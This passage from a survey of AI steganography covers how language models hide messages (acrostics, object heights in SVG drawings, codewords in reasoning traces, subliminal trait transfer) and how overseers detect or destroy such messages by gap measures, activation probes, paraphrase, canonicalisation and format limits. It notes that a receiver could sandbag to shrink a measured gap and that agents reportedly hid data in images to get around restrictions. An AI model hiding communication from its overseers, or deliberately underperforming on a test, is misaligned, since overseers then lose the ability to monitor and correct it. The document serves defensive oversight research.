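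Anthropic says that its mark contains nothing about the user or the conversation, and OpenAI says that its detector doesn't identify users or reveal prompts. Some people doubt such assurances, and *Watermarks Without Verification* lists secret identification among four common complaints. Ordinary prose has enough capacity for it, since ArcMark can fit 4 bytes in 300 tokens, enough to distinguish 4.3 billion accounts. Users can't tell by reading the text whether a distortion-free mark contains a user number, because it looks the same to them either way.

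A watermark might also help an overseer detect covert messages, because both use the same random choices. An encoding program that took over the sampling to hide a payload would normally displace the company's mark. One unmarked reply would be weak evidence, since OpenAI's detector misses about 5% of marked psychology passages even at 400 tokens, but a long series of them would be much stronger. This check would not catch a model that hides messages itself through what it decides to write, because the company's software would still do the sampling and add the mark.

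## What language models hide without a separate encoder

A language model without an encoding program doesn't control the sampling, so it can reliably produce a particular word only by making that word very likely. Suppose a model would normally write "cheap" and "inexpensive" equally often, and uses the choice to hide one bit. If it raises the probability of the word that encodes the bit to only 60%, the wrong word still appears 40% of the time, and the receiver learns an average of 0.03 bits. At 99%, the receiver learns 0.92 bits.

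The model also has to work out which word is the right one. Unlike an encoding program, which keeps an exact record of the bits it has sent, a model has to keep track of its place in the payload while composing a sensible answer. It also can't take back a word that leaves no natural way to write the next bit. It could plan everything in its reasoning trace first, but an overseer who reads the trace would see the plan. The reader has to recognise the pattern and pick out the right letters or words without error, which is hard for language models because they process tokens, not letters.

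Patterns simple enough for a model to produce use little of the available entropy. In an acrostic, the first letter of each sentence carries at most log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A sentence of 20 tokens with 1 bit of entropy each has 20 bits, so even an acrostic that used every letter equally often would leave more than three quarters of them unused. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, a 2026 paper, shows that training can teach a model to hide nearly as many bits as the entropy allows, although a classifier given the model's full token probabilities could still identify the texts with hidden messages.

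### What three models hid on request

In 2025 Artem Karpov and colleagues found that language models had only a rudimentary ability to hide messages, but did markedly better when given an explicit procedure. Later tests have looked more closely at what makes the task difficult.

Tailor and colleagues asked three smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to answer everyday requests while hiding a short private message in each answer using one of six encoding rules. Each model wrote 400 answers under each rule, for a total of 7,200 across the three models. Each model was then given the rule and asked to recover the messages from its own answers. Gemini recovered 89% of its messages, Claude 59% and GPT 53%.

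These rates measure communication rather than secrecy, and some answers contained the encoded string where any reviewer could have noticed it. The rates also do little to explain why a message failed to arrive, so the researchers wrote a program that searched each answer for the message. It found 168 messages that the model had failed to read. An overseer who tested only whether two models could communicate would have counted those answers as harmless.

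The program also reconstructed messages in 706 answers, 675 of them written by Gemini, from patterns in the lengths or first letters of words that the instructions had not specified. The rules described how to turn a message into symbols, but some left open where to put the symbols. The patterns are unlikely to be due to chance, because the same searches found nothing in 1,500 answers that the researchers paired with unrelated messages. But the researchers added some of these searches after looking at the answers, so they treat the result as exploratory.

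The discovery moved Gemini ahead of GPT. With the original searches, the program confirmed a message in 49% of GPT's answers and 43% of Gemini's. The added searches raised Gemini's share to 71%, while GPT's stayed at about 50%. The reader got another 946 messages right even though the program found them neither encoded nor openly written in the answers. Some may be lucky guesses, but others may use patterns that nobody has thought to search for, which a filter built from a list of known tricks would also miss.

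Models differed enormously as readers of the same texts. On 158 answers with one of the unplanned patterns, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one, although all three had the same rule. Gemini had written 153 of those answers itself, so it may have had an advantage in reading its own habits. To find out what the other two were missing, Tailor and colleagues took 72 of Gemini's answers and helped the readers in stages:

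| Help given to the reader | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions only | 5 of 72 | 16 of 72 |
| Explanation of how to extract the symbols | 57 of 72 | 30 of 72 |
| The correct symbols themselves | 56 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

GPT could turn symbols into a message without error but often failed to extract the symbols from the text. Claude mostly needed to be told where to look. Claude's score doesn't rise in the last row, possibly because that row requires an exact match while the others ignore capitals and punctuation.

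The models had trouble planning their answers. One rule needed nearly two sentences for every letter of the message, so a twelve-letter message would take 23 sentences. GPT followed this rule correctly in only 17 of 400 answers, and 337 of its answers were too short. Gemini followed it correctly in 338 answers and Claude in 262. Even a correct answer may look odd to a reviewer if it uses 23 sentences to reply to a simple question.

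Even the successful readings probably overstate how many bits got through. The researchers changed single letters of a hidden message, for example turning "media molds us" into "meeia molds us". Gemini returned the original phrase after 44 of 58 such changes and the altered message after only four. It seems to have filled in likely English where its reading was uncertain. The undetectable methods need a scrambled payload, which a reader could not guess this way.

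### Messages in drawings

SVG is a code format that describes a picture as a list of shapes, with numbers for their positions, sizes and colours. A browser turns the code into an image. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to write SVG pictures that hid 50 short messages, and let it choose the method. In 33 of the pictures, the model drew a row of similar objects and used the height of each one to represent a letter. The most common scene was a city skyline at night.

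In *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, Dellinger (2026) reports that a new session of Fable, shown only the finished pictures, read 39 of the 50 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read 44. With only 50 pictures, the difference could easily be chance. Neither reader knew the scheme in advance, but both had instructions to look for a message and could use programming tools.

Most of these messages were therefore not hidden, even though a casual viewer would notice only a lake under a starry sky. The cautious convention is to assume an observer who knows everything except a secret key, and these pictures had no key. Fable had to choose a scheme obvious enough for a reader to find without prior agreement, and an overseer can find it the same way. A sender and receiver who shared a key could use a less obvious scheme, so Astra's 88% doesn't show how well an overseer would do against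 them.

An overseer also has to think to look for a hidden message. Dellinger reports that one person who tried the example picture on both models had to use quite leading prompts before the models found the message. Telling every monitor to search every picture would help, but would cause false alarms on ordinary drawings whose objects happen to form a pattern.

The payloads were small compared with what an image can hold. One message had 40 characters, each a letter or a space, so it carried at most 190 bits. An encoding program that controls the starting noise of an image generator can put 16,384 bits into one picture, as described earlier. But Fable was asked to hide a given short message, so the experiment doesn't show how much it could have hidden.

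An SVG file is both code and an image, so an overseer who allowed a system to write code but not pictures would have to decide whether to allow it. A parser checks that each shape is well formed, but not where the stars go. If each of 40 stars could appear at any of 100 heights with equal probability, the heights alone would have 266 bits of entropy. Regular spacing is easier to see in the code's exact coordinates than in the picture, but models may also choose round numbers for innocent reasons.

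Models may also hide information when researchers haven't asked them to. Dellinger recalls that OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions during the hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An agent that can run programs may also be able to write its own encoder, and the limits on how much a model can hide unaided would then no longer apply.

### Transmission without intent

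A system can store information where people don't see it simply because training rewards the result. In 2017 Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler described this in CycleGAN, a pair of neural networks that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded maps that looked real and rebuilt photographs that matched the originals. The rebuilt photographs contained roof details that were not visible in the maps. The first network had stored these details as faint patterns in the maps, which the second had learned to decode, because this satisfied both goals.

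Language models can pass on traits even less visibly, through what Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. In 2025 they gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated data. As *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure, the data might be number sequences, program code or reasoning traces, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A "student" model trained on what is left sometimes acquires the trait, while a control student trained on data from an ordinary teacher does not.

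This channel is very slow, since a typical training set uses thousands of number sequences to convey which of ten animals the teacher prefers, which is only 3.3 bits. But the number of bits is a poor measure of the danger if the trait is a tendency to misbehave. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors (behaviours that only a particular input triggers) can also pass between models. In one experiment, students learned to imitate small random neural networks with four outputs each. Across three such networks, the students did better than a simple linear approximation on three, two and one of the outputs. These students trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 candidate tokens at each step, which contain much more information than the text alone.

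Later papers disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) says researchers had found it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. LoRA is an efficient form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same initial weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

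Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) found exceptions to all three claims in small models. The trait passed when they trained all of the student's weights without LoRA, and also when the teacher and student had different initial weights. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and how much the probability rose for those students.

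| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin makes a very large difference, working rather like a key that nobody chose, but it is not strictly necessary. In rare cases, the probability rose by as much as 61 points between Pythia models with different weights and data order, so training models separately does not guarantee safety.

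Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In Pythia, at least, much of the signal was therefore in these frequencies, which an overseer could count. In earlier experiments with chat models, similar changes removed most of the effect, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

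Filtering the training text is no defence if the student learns directly from the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, the student wrote all of the training text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next token. The student still picked up the preference, with less training than in the number experiments. Removing animal names from those probabilities greatly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

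Data can also contain hidden information that no student picks up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that two Llama 3 students hardly changed after training. But SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt that would explain a set of outputs, approximately recovered the teacher's instructions from the same data. A failed transfer is therefore not good evidence that the data contains no hidden information.

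### Defining a hidden message without innocent examples

Counting the numbers a teacher model produces exposes its bias only if the overseer knows how often an unbiased teacher would produce them. Researchers who add the bias themselves can compare the model with a clean copy, but an overseer who suspects habits from the model's original training has no such copy. The model's past outputs are an unreliable reference because they may contain the same hidden messages, and so are other models, because they write differently for unrelated reasons. Anwar and colleagues call the search for a reference circular because collecting reasoning traces without hidden messages requires already knowing which traces contain them.

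Comparing a model with its earlier version only partly helps to detect hidden data, because any further training changes how a model writes. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) proves that a model can hide large amounts of data while its output statistics change no more than they would in normal training.

Anwar and colleagues propose to measure what a text does for its reader. They have two readers attempt a task with and without the suspect text. The receiver knows the code, if there is one, while the "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Their measure is

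steganographic gap = receiver's gain from the text − sentinel's gain from the text,

where each gain is an improvement in the best score that kind of reader can achieve, such as its accuracy. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives 0 if the text helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

One test used models trained to track a series of coin flips while using codewords for heads and tails. The reasoning trace improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points, but a sentinel without the codewords gained only about 4 points, for a normalised gap of 0.92. A sentinel that knew half the codewords gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29.

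Under this definition, a model can use a code without hiding anything. Anwar and colleagues trained another model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, then to decide each case from the summary. An untrained copy of the model predicted the decisions from the tone just as well, with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues ran the earlier experiment that inspired this one. Their model also began with open cues such as tone, but moved to a private code after much longer training.

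The messages in Fable's drawings were not hidden from Astra under the definition. Neither reader could have guessed the message without a picture, so Fable gained 78 points as receiver and Astra gained 88 as sentinel, a gap of −10 points. If Astra had received no hint and found nothing, the measured gap would have been 78 points. The definition uses the best score a reader can achieve, so that figure would be a measurement error caused by a poor prompt.

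This approach can in principle detect messages that no test on the text could find, because even a perfectly secure message must change what its receiver does to be useful. It also gives more weight to useful information than to large payloads, so one bit that reveals which unit test to cheat on can produce a larger gap than a thousand irrelevant bits. But the overseer must be able to run the receiver safely, both with and without the text. This is practical when the receiver is a model reading its own reasoning trace, but impossible when it is an unknown human accomplice.

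The choice of task can decide the result. When Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words of mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable, a sentinel could still use the trace to answer the problem, so the gap was near zero. The gap was large when the task was to find remarks in the trace about being under evaluation. An overseer who tests for the wrong hidden information may therefore find nothing. A receiver could also make the gap look small by waiting until after the test to use the message, or by deliberately doing badly. Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret, because a receiver that ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious, and one that tried to match the sentinel's score would have to guess what that score was.

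A gap can also reflect a difference in ability alone. In the 158 answers that three models read, Claude would make a very poor sentinel for Gemini, with a normalised gap of 0.99. Yet Claude had the same encoding rule as Gemini, and there was no secret key to find. The explanations that Tailor and colleagues added for the other 72 answers helped it a lot. Because ability can cause a gap, Anwar and colleagues recommend using several sentinels of different strengths. In their coin-flip test, giving a sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap, because it worked out the codewords more often.

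### Signs inside the model

A model that chooses words according to a secret has to represent the secret in its internal calculations when it chooses them. Westphal and colleagues looked for this representation in models they had trained to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the network's internal values (activations). In the later layers, probes recovered the secret up to 33% more accurately in the trained models than in the original ones. The difference persisted even when nobody could decode the secret from the text.

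Any model that reads the prompt will represent the secret in it to some extent, so the overseer has to compare the model with the original. This requires access to both models' activations and an original that doesn't hide secrets itself. Training a probe also requires examples in which the secret is known, so the overseer needs some idea of what the model might be leaking. That is reasonable to expect for passwords or customer records, but much less so for a message the model composed itself.

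Activations can also reveal unintended transmission. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the teacher's trait to a single direction in its activations, meaning one pattern of increases and decreases across them. Removing this pattern while the teacher wrote its data nearly eliminated the effect on students. Adding it to an ordinary model with no special prompt produced data that passed on the trait. An operator who knows which trait to look for could check a model's activations for such a direction before training on its output, even if that output is only numbers.

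## Removing hidden messages by rewriting the output

An overseer can destroy a hidden message without finding it. Twentieth-century postal censors deleted lovers' X's from letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams, as Anderson and Petitcolas recount in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998). One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back "is father dead or deceased?" The new wording would have destroyed any message that depended on the exact word, and the recipient's question suggested that the original telegram had contained one.

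An active observer who alters every output can disrupt hidden messages without detecting them, even if they are perfectly secure. In list decoding, for example, replacing a single word makes the receiver eliminate the real message from its list of candidates. Rewriting every output also avoids the false alarms that make detectors hard to use when hidden messages are rare, but any loss of quality also affects outputs with no hidden message.

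Hopper and colleagues proved that a hidden message can be both secret and robust against an active warden, as long as there are limits on what the warden may change. A sender without a secret key is in a much weaker position. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that the number of errors needed to destroy a message sent without a key grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. If the cover is 100 times as long, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors, so the warden can destroy a message spread over a longer cover by corrupting a smaller share of it.

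### What a canonical form removes

As with prose, the entropy of any output is the entropy of its content plus the entropy of its form given that content. If a rewriter turns all outputs with the same content into one canonical form, its result depends only on the content, so no encoding scheme can send more bits through the rewriter than the entropy of the content. Picking a new form at random removes just as much hidden information, provided that the choice doesn't depend on the original form.

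Partial rewriting leaves some hidden information recoverable. Suppose a text has 1,000 free choices between two equally common words, each carrying one hidden bit. If the rewriter replaces half of these choices with random ones, 75% of the bits still arrive correctly, and with ideal error correction the text can still carry a message of about 189 bits. If the rewriter replaces 90% of the choices, that falls to about 7 bits.

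The rewriter also has to know which differences are matters of form rather than content. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk et al., 2003) introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of accuracy that is acceptable to users but destroys hidden messages. For network protocols, the specification determines this level, so a rewriter can completely close certain hidden channels, but for pictures the level depends on what people can see.

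### Sorted keys and fixed number formats

*RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a canonical form for JSON so that different computers calculate the same digital signature for the same data. Its rules also remove hidden messages. The table shows the raw capacity of some choices in a record before and after a program applies the standard.

| Choice | Rule | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
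| Order of ten keys | Sort them | 21.8 | 0 |
| Spaces and line breaks between items | Delete them | No limit | 0 |
| 4.50 or 4.5 | Write 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Order of five items in a list | Keep it | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Five meaningless digits in a temperature | Keep them | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Invisible characters in a text field | Keep them | No limit | No limit |

The standard keeps the order of a list because the order may matter, as in a set of directions. It also forbids any change to the characters in a text field, so zero-width characters and look-alike letters remain. Numbers keep their values to about 17 significant digits, far more than most sensors can measure accurately.

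An overseer who knows what the fields mean can have a program apply stricter rules, such as sorting lists whose order is irrelevant, rounding temperatures to the accuracy of the sensor and converting text to a standard set of characters. Only the information in the values themselves then remains, such as which of four status codes the system reports.

Canonical JSON has almost no drawbacks for software, although whole numbers above about nine quadrillion can lose their last digits unless the system stores them as text. It is less pleasant for people to read. In a postal record that Rundgren and colleagues use as an example, alphabetical order puts the address and city before the name, and the whole record is on one line.

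### Programs

A code formatter, such as Black for Python or gofmt for Go, rewrites most of a program's spacing in a fixed style. It doesn't change the names, comments or order of statements. The short function in the section on code had a raw capacity of 16.6 bits, and a formatter would remove none of them. Renaming the variables to v1, v2 and so on would remove 12 bits. Putting independent statements in a fixed order would remove another 2.6, and writing equivalent expressions the same way would remove the remaining 2.

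Renaming matters most because much of the variety in code is in its names, but it also makes a program harder to maintain. An overseer could give reviewers the original and release only a compiled version, which leaves out the comments, the layout and many of the names. If the overseer does the compiling, the system also can't hide data in the choice among equivalent machine instructions, as Hydan did. No published test seems to have measured how many hidden bits survive formatting, renaming and compilation in turn.

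No tool can rewrite every program into a canonical form, where two programs end up with the same text exactly when they do the same thing. Take any program P, and write a second program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "done". If P eventually stops, the second program does the same thing as one that only prints "done", so the tool would give both the same text. If P runs forever, the second program never prints anything, so the tool would give them different texts. Comparing the texts would therefore show whether P stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program.

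The proof doesn't rule out canonical forms for simpler languages. A rule that combines ten yes-or-no conditions has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a table of its answers can serve as a canonical form, but with 40 conditions the table would have about a trillion rows. In ordinary programming languages, a sender can easily find equivalent programs that a formatter doesn't convert to the same text, such as two that sort a list in different ways.

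### Paraphrase by another model

For prose, the usual method is to have a second model reword the text. Rewording leaves any payload carried by the meaning intact, and removing it would make the text less useful to the user. In the earlier example of three cities chosen from twenty, listing the cities alphabetically would reduce the raw capacity from 12.7 bits to 10.2, but the user would no longer know which city the chatbot recommends most.

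Ordinary rewording can leave much of the hidden information intact. In *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026), four open models paraphrased reasoning traces that each carried about four to six hidden bits. The receiver recovered the exact message in 12% to 90% of cases when it relied on set phrases, and in 30% to 99% when it relied on the general pattern of the reasoning. The paraphrased traces were almost as useful for finding the right answer, with accuracy within about one percentage point of that of the originals.

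Zhou and May then told the paraphraser which pattern to even out. On science questions, exact recovery fell from 89–99% to 20–41%. Guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. An overseer would rarely have such a precise hint. Using a different model as the paraphraser changed recovery by anywhere from a 38-point decrease to a 29-point increase, so a test of one paraphraser is weak evidence of how another would perform.

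These tests are much harder than many in the literature on robust hiding. In those, Yan and colleagues write, the active attacker typically replaces, deletes or inserts words. A thorough paraphrase does all three and also changes the sentence structure. It usually destroys the operator's own watermark too, so the rewriting model may have to add a new one.

Paraphrasing can also expose a hidden message instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to paraphrase the coin-flip traces, which used codewords for heads and tails. They rewarded it for reducing the receiver's advantage over a reader who didn't know the codewords, and penalised it if the receiver's answer changed. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the advantage by making the hidden information plain to both readers. A paraphraser trained only to preserve answers had no such effect. The result is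 promising, but the case was easy because the code had only four words and the training required access to the receiver.

Anthropic has used paraphrase to test for hidden reasoning, according to Anwar and colleagues. The company collects reasoning traces from a trained model and has another model paraphrase them. It then trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered traces and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy does better, the paraphrase may have removed hidden reasoning, or it may have dropped a legitimate step of the argument. If the copies do equally well, the result is just as ambiguous, because hidden reasoning may have survived the paraphrase, or neither copy may have learned to use it.

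When the worry is that an outsider will receive the hidden messages, the overseer can withhold the reasoning trace and release only the answer. That doesn't work when the model is leaving messages for itself. Preventing the model from reasoning at all reduced accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points in Zhou and May's tests.

### Recompression and regeneration of pictures

The simplest defence for pictures is to replace the lowest bit of every colour value with a random one. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) notes that this destroys anything hidden in those bits and does not visibly change pictures that contain no hidden message. In a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels, this removes up to 196,608 hidden bits and leaves a PSNR of about 51 decibels, which is very little distortion. A message stored in larger or more widespread changes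 would survive.

The same treatment works on trained model files, which also consist of long lists of numbers. Agrawal and colleagues overwrote the low-order bits of the numbers in ten kinds of model that sort malware into families. In every kind, they could overwrite most of the bits before accuracy fell, as much as 44.74 megabytes in one model.

*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) compares several treatments on 64 generated pictures with messages hidden by Pulsar. Frants and Agaian's own method adds a little noise to a picture, makes small changes likely to disrupt a receiver's attempt to reverse the generation process, and then removes the noise with an image model. They counted a message as destroyed if more than 48% of its bits were wrong.

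| Treatment | Messages destroyed | Wrong bits | PSNR in decibels | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 28.8% | No change | 0.3 |
| Slight blur | 13% | 47.1% | 38.4 | 2 |
| Shrink and enlarge again | 59% | 48.2% | 36.3 | 2 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89% | 48.5% | 43.4 | 2 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 49.3% | 37.5 | 2 |
| Strong blur | 100% | 49.0% | 30.4 | 2 |
| Add and remove noise | 8% | 47.0% | 50.5 | 28 |
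| Add and remove noise, with targeted changes | 98% | 48.6% | 46.3 | 83 |

The second column is misleading for the weaker treatments. Even in untouched pictures, 29% of the bits were wrong, probably because the payload of 65,536 bits was too large for Pulsar. If errors are independent and equally likely for every bit, about 8,800 bits of the payload were usable. Adding and removing noise destroyed only 8% of the messages by the official count, but it left only about 170 usable bits, or 2% of the number in untouched pictures. After JPEG compression at quality 70, the same calculation gives about ten bits, which may just be an artefact of estimating capacity from accuracy.

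The targeted method did the least visible damage of the treatments that destroyed nearly all messages. But the test favoured it, because the defence used the same image model as the sender. Other hiding methods are less fragile than Pulsar. About half the payload in Li and colleagues' generated pictures survived much stronger JPEG compression, so an overseer can't rely on recompression against all hiding methods.

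Regeneration has the same limit as paraphrase when the message is in what the picture shows. Robinette and Johnson (2025), in *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation*, consider messages encoded in the position of an object. Cleaning up the pixels leaves the object where it was, so the overseer has to move or remove it. Their tool marks the object's outline, widens it by a small margin and has an image generator fill the gap with background. A wider margin removes more of the object but also more of the surrounding picture. An overseer would have to rearrange the stars in Claude Fable's starry skies to remove the messages hidden there.

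### Sound

Many ways of hiding data in sound rely on the receiver knowing exactly which samples to read. Anderson and Petitcolas broke such schemes by deleting a few samples at random and duplicating about as many. This shifted the sound by a few hundred-thousandths of a second, which was enough to confuse a typical scheme of the time. In classical music, they could delete or duplicate one sample in 500 without anyone in their laboratory hearing a difference. With more sophisticated filtering, they could change one sample in 50 in speech, or about 880 samples per second at CD quality.

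Newer methods, such as the one for generated sound effects, can be much more robust. For speech, an overseer could go further by transcribing the words and having a trusted program read them in a standard voice. This would remove any payload in the original sound, along with the speaker's tone and emphasis, but it would not remove a payload in the choice of words.

### Subliminal-free protocols and reverse firewalls

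Cryptographers have studied the same problem since Simmons found that digital signatures could carry hidden messages. In 1988 Yvo Desmedt described authentication systems in which an active warden alters the part of a message that proves who sent it, leaving almost no room for a payload. In protocols where the sender has to prove something, the sender can still convey one bit by deliberately failing the proof.

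Another solution is to leave the sender no choice about the output. Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, so the signature adds no capacity for hidden data. Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway recommended the same approach for encryption in 2014. In their schemes, a counter replaces the random numbers that encryption software normally picks, and each message has only one correct encrypted form.

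Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), add randomness instead. A reverse firewall sits between a possibly compromised computer and the outside world, and re-randomises what the computer sends. The ElGamal encryption system shows how this can work. Everyone knows a number g and the receiver's public key h. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and sends the pair

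(gʳ, m·hʳ).

Every r gives a valid encryption of m, so a compromised computer could use its choice of r to leak a secret. The firewall picks its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ, which gives

(gʳ⁺ˢ, m·hʳ⁺ˢ).

The receiver still decrypts the rewritten ciphertext to m. The exponents wrap around like hours on a clock, so every value of r + s is equally likely, whatever r was. This erases the sender's choice of r, and the firewall needs only public information to do it.

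Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz define success with a game much like the warden's game. An adversary writes a corrupted version of the sender's software. He then sees messages that have passed through the firewall and has to say whether the corrupted or the honest version sent them. The firewall resists leaks if no feasible strategy does noticeably better than guessing. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show how to convert any protocol into one with a firewall that prevents leaks to an eavesdropper.

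A reverse firewall can't remove a payload from the message m itself. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that in some protocols for delivering a message chosen by the sender, no firewall can stop the sender from leaking information to the receiver. Their model also leaves out timing, so a real firewall has to forward messages on a fixed schedule. *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen, describes another assumption typical in this field, that the corrupted device still does its job. An AI system that can refuse a task or give a useless answer may not meet this assumption.

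*True2F* (2018) applies this idea to the security tokens that people use to log in to websites. The token and a firewall produce each signature together, so a malicious token can't leak secrets through its choice among valid signatures.

These systems come with proofs because "the same content" has an exact meaning. Two ElGamal pairs are equivalent if they decrypt to the same m, and the firewall can choose uniformly at random from all the equivalent pairs. For prose, nobody can list every sentence that means the same as "father is dead", and a paraphraser's new wording depends on the old wording in ways that nobody can calculate. An overseer could give the paraphraser many pairs of texts with the same meaning and test whether a classifier can identify which text in a pair produced a given paraphrase. If the classifier failed, that would be evidence only against the kinds of hidden message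 it could detect.

### When the rewriter is untrustworthy

A rewriting model could hide a message of its own in how it words the output. If it chooses evenly among 1,000 equally good paraphrases, it can hide almost 10 bits. A model from the same family as the sender may also recognise the sender's code and preserve it. Using an older or simpler model that the overseer trusts would reduce both risks, but it is more likely to garble a difficult argument.

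A canonical form is much easier to check than a paraphrase. Two independently written programs should produce exactly the same sorted record, so any difference shows that one of them is faulty or malicious. The overseer can check a paraphrase by repeating the sampling with the recorded random numbers, but this doesn't catch a model that learned in training to prefer certain words.

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz require that a reverse firewall hold no secrets and that users be able to place several in a row. With ElGamal, one honest firewall in the row is enough, because adding one truly random number makes the whole sum random. In a chain of paraphrasers, however, the last one decides the final wording, so an honest model before it can't stop it from adding a message.

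*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check the traffic of AI data centres when the two parties distrust each other's equipment. A warden overwrites the free fields in each packet's header, such as the starting number of a connection. Fixed values would close the hidden channel, but attackers could predict them and hijack connections, so the two sides generate random values together before the packets arrive. The warden also resets the timing of the packets. The inspector's own hash processor could leak data through the timing of its reports, so a second device, controlled by the party being inspected, resets that timing too. The inspector can check that this device hasn't altered the reports.

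## The argument for restricting output formats, premise by premise

Rewriting removes hidden messages after a system has produced its output. An overseer can also try to prevent them by letting the system write only in formats that leave it few choices, such as short records instead of essays. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. Some formats leave less room for hidden messages than others.
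2. An overseer can make a system keep to such a format.
3. The system can still do useful work in it.
4. The system cannot make up the lost room somewhere else.
5. The bits that remain are too few to do harm.

The full argument needs all five, although a strict format may still be worth having if one of them is only partly true.

### Less room in some formats

Formats are hard to rank because hidden capacity also depends on the model, the task and the observer. In the measurements above, models had more entropy in a strict but obscure chip language than in a common one, and some prose was as predictable as code. A format with fewer choices could have a larger undetectable capacity if observers are worse at inspecting it. For example, a company might replace written reports, which its staff read closely, with long tables of numbers that nobody looks at. Staff who might have noticed a strange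 phrase in a report would probably miss a strange value in a table.

However, an overseer needs only an upper limit for the format in use, not a general ranking, and can sometimes find that limit by counting. If a format permits N different outputs, each output can carry at most log₂ N bits, no matter which model produces it or how careless the observer is. For example, a record with one of four status codes, a day of the month and a yes or no has 4 × 31 × 2 = 248 possible versions, so it can carry just under 8 bits.

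A single free-text field makes the limit useless. Adding a 200-character comment to the record, using the 95 printable characters on a US keyboard, raises the limit by 200 × log₂ 95 = 1,314 bits. The comment's entropy would normally be far lower, but to use that lower figure, the overseer has to estimate it for the particular model and task. The premise is therefore certain for formats with a short list of possible outputs, but only a rough tendency for code and other formats that allow free choices.

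### Enforcing a format

A prompt can ask for a format, but the model may not comply. Grammar-constrained generation makes the format compulsory. The operator supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines which outputs are valid. For JSON, the rules usually come from a schema, which lists the fields of a record and the type of value each one accepts. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how this works at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The provider's software converts the schema into a form, such as a finite-state automaton, from which it can look up the valid next tokens at every point. It then removes all the other tokens before sampling:

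p′(token) = p(token) / Z for a valid token, and 0 for any other,

where Z is the total probability of the valid tokens.

Suppose a model writing a loan record has reached the field "approved", which accepts only "true" or "false". The model gives "true" a probability of 0.5, "false" 0.2 and "probably" 0.3, so Z is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The software then writes "true" with a probability of 0.71 and "false" with a probability of 0.29. The model can't write "probably", however high a probability it gives the word, because the operator's software does the sampling.

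Removing tokens reduces the number of possible outputs, but it can increase the entropy of a single choice. If a model assigns 92% probability to an invalid token and 4% to each of two valid ones, the choice has 0.48 bits of entropy. After the software removes the invalid token, the two valid tokens are equally likely, and the entropy is 1 bit. An overseer should therefore measure entropy with the grammar switched on.

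A more serious objection is that a record can be valid without being in canonical form. A JSON schema doesn't fix key order, spacing or the contents of text fields, and other values can be anything their types allow. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes that a schema fixes a record's shape but not the intent behind it.

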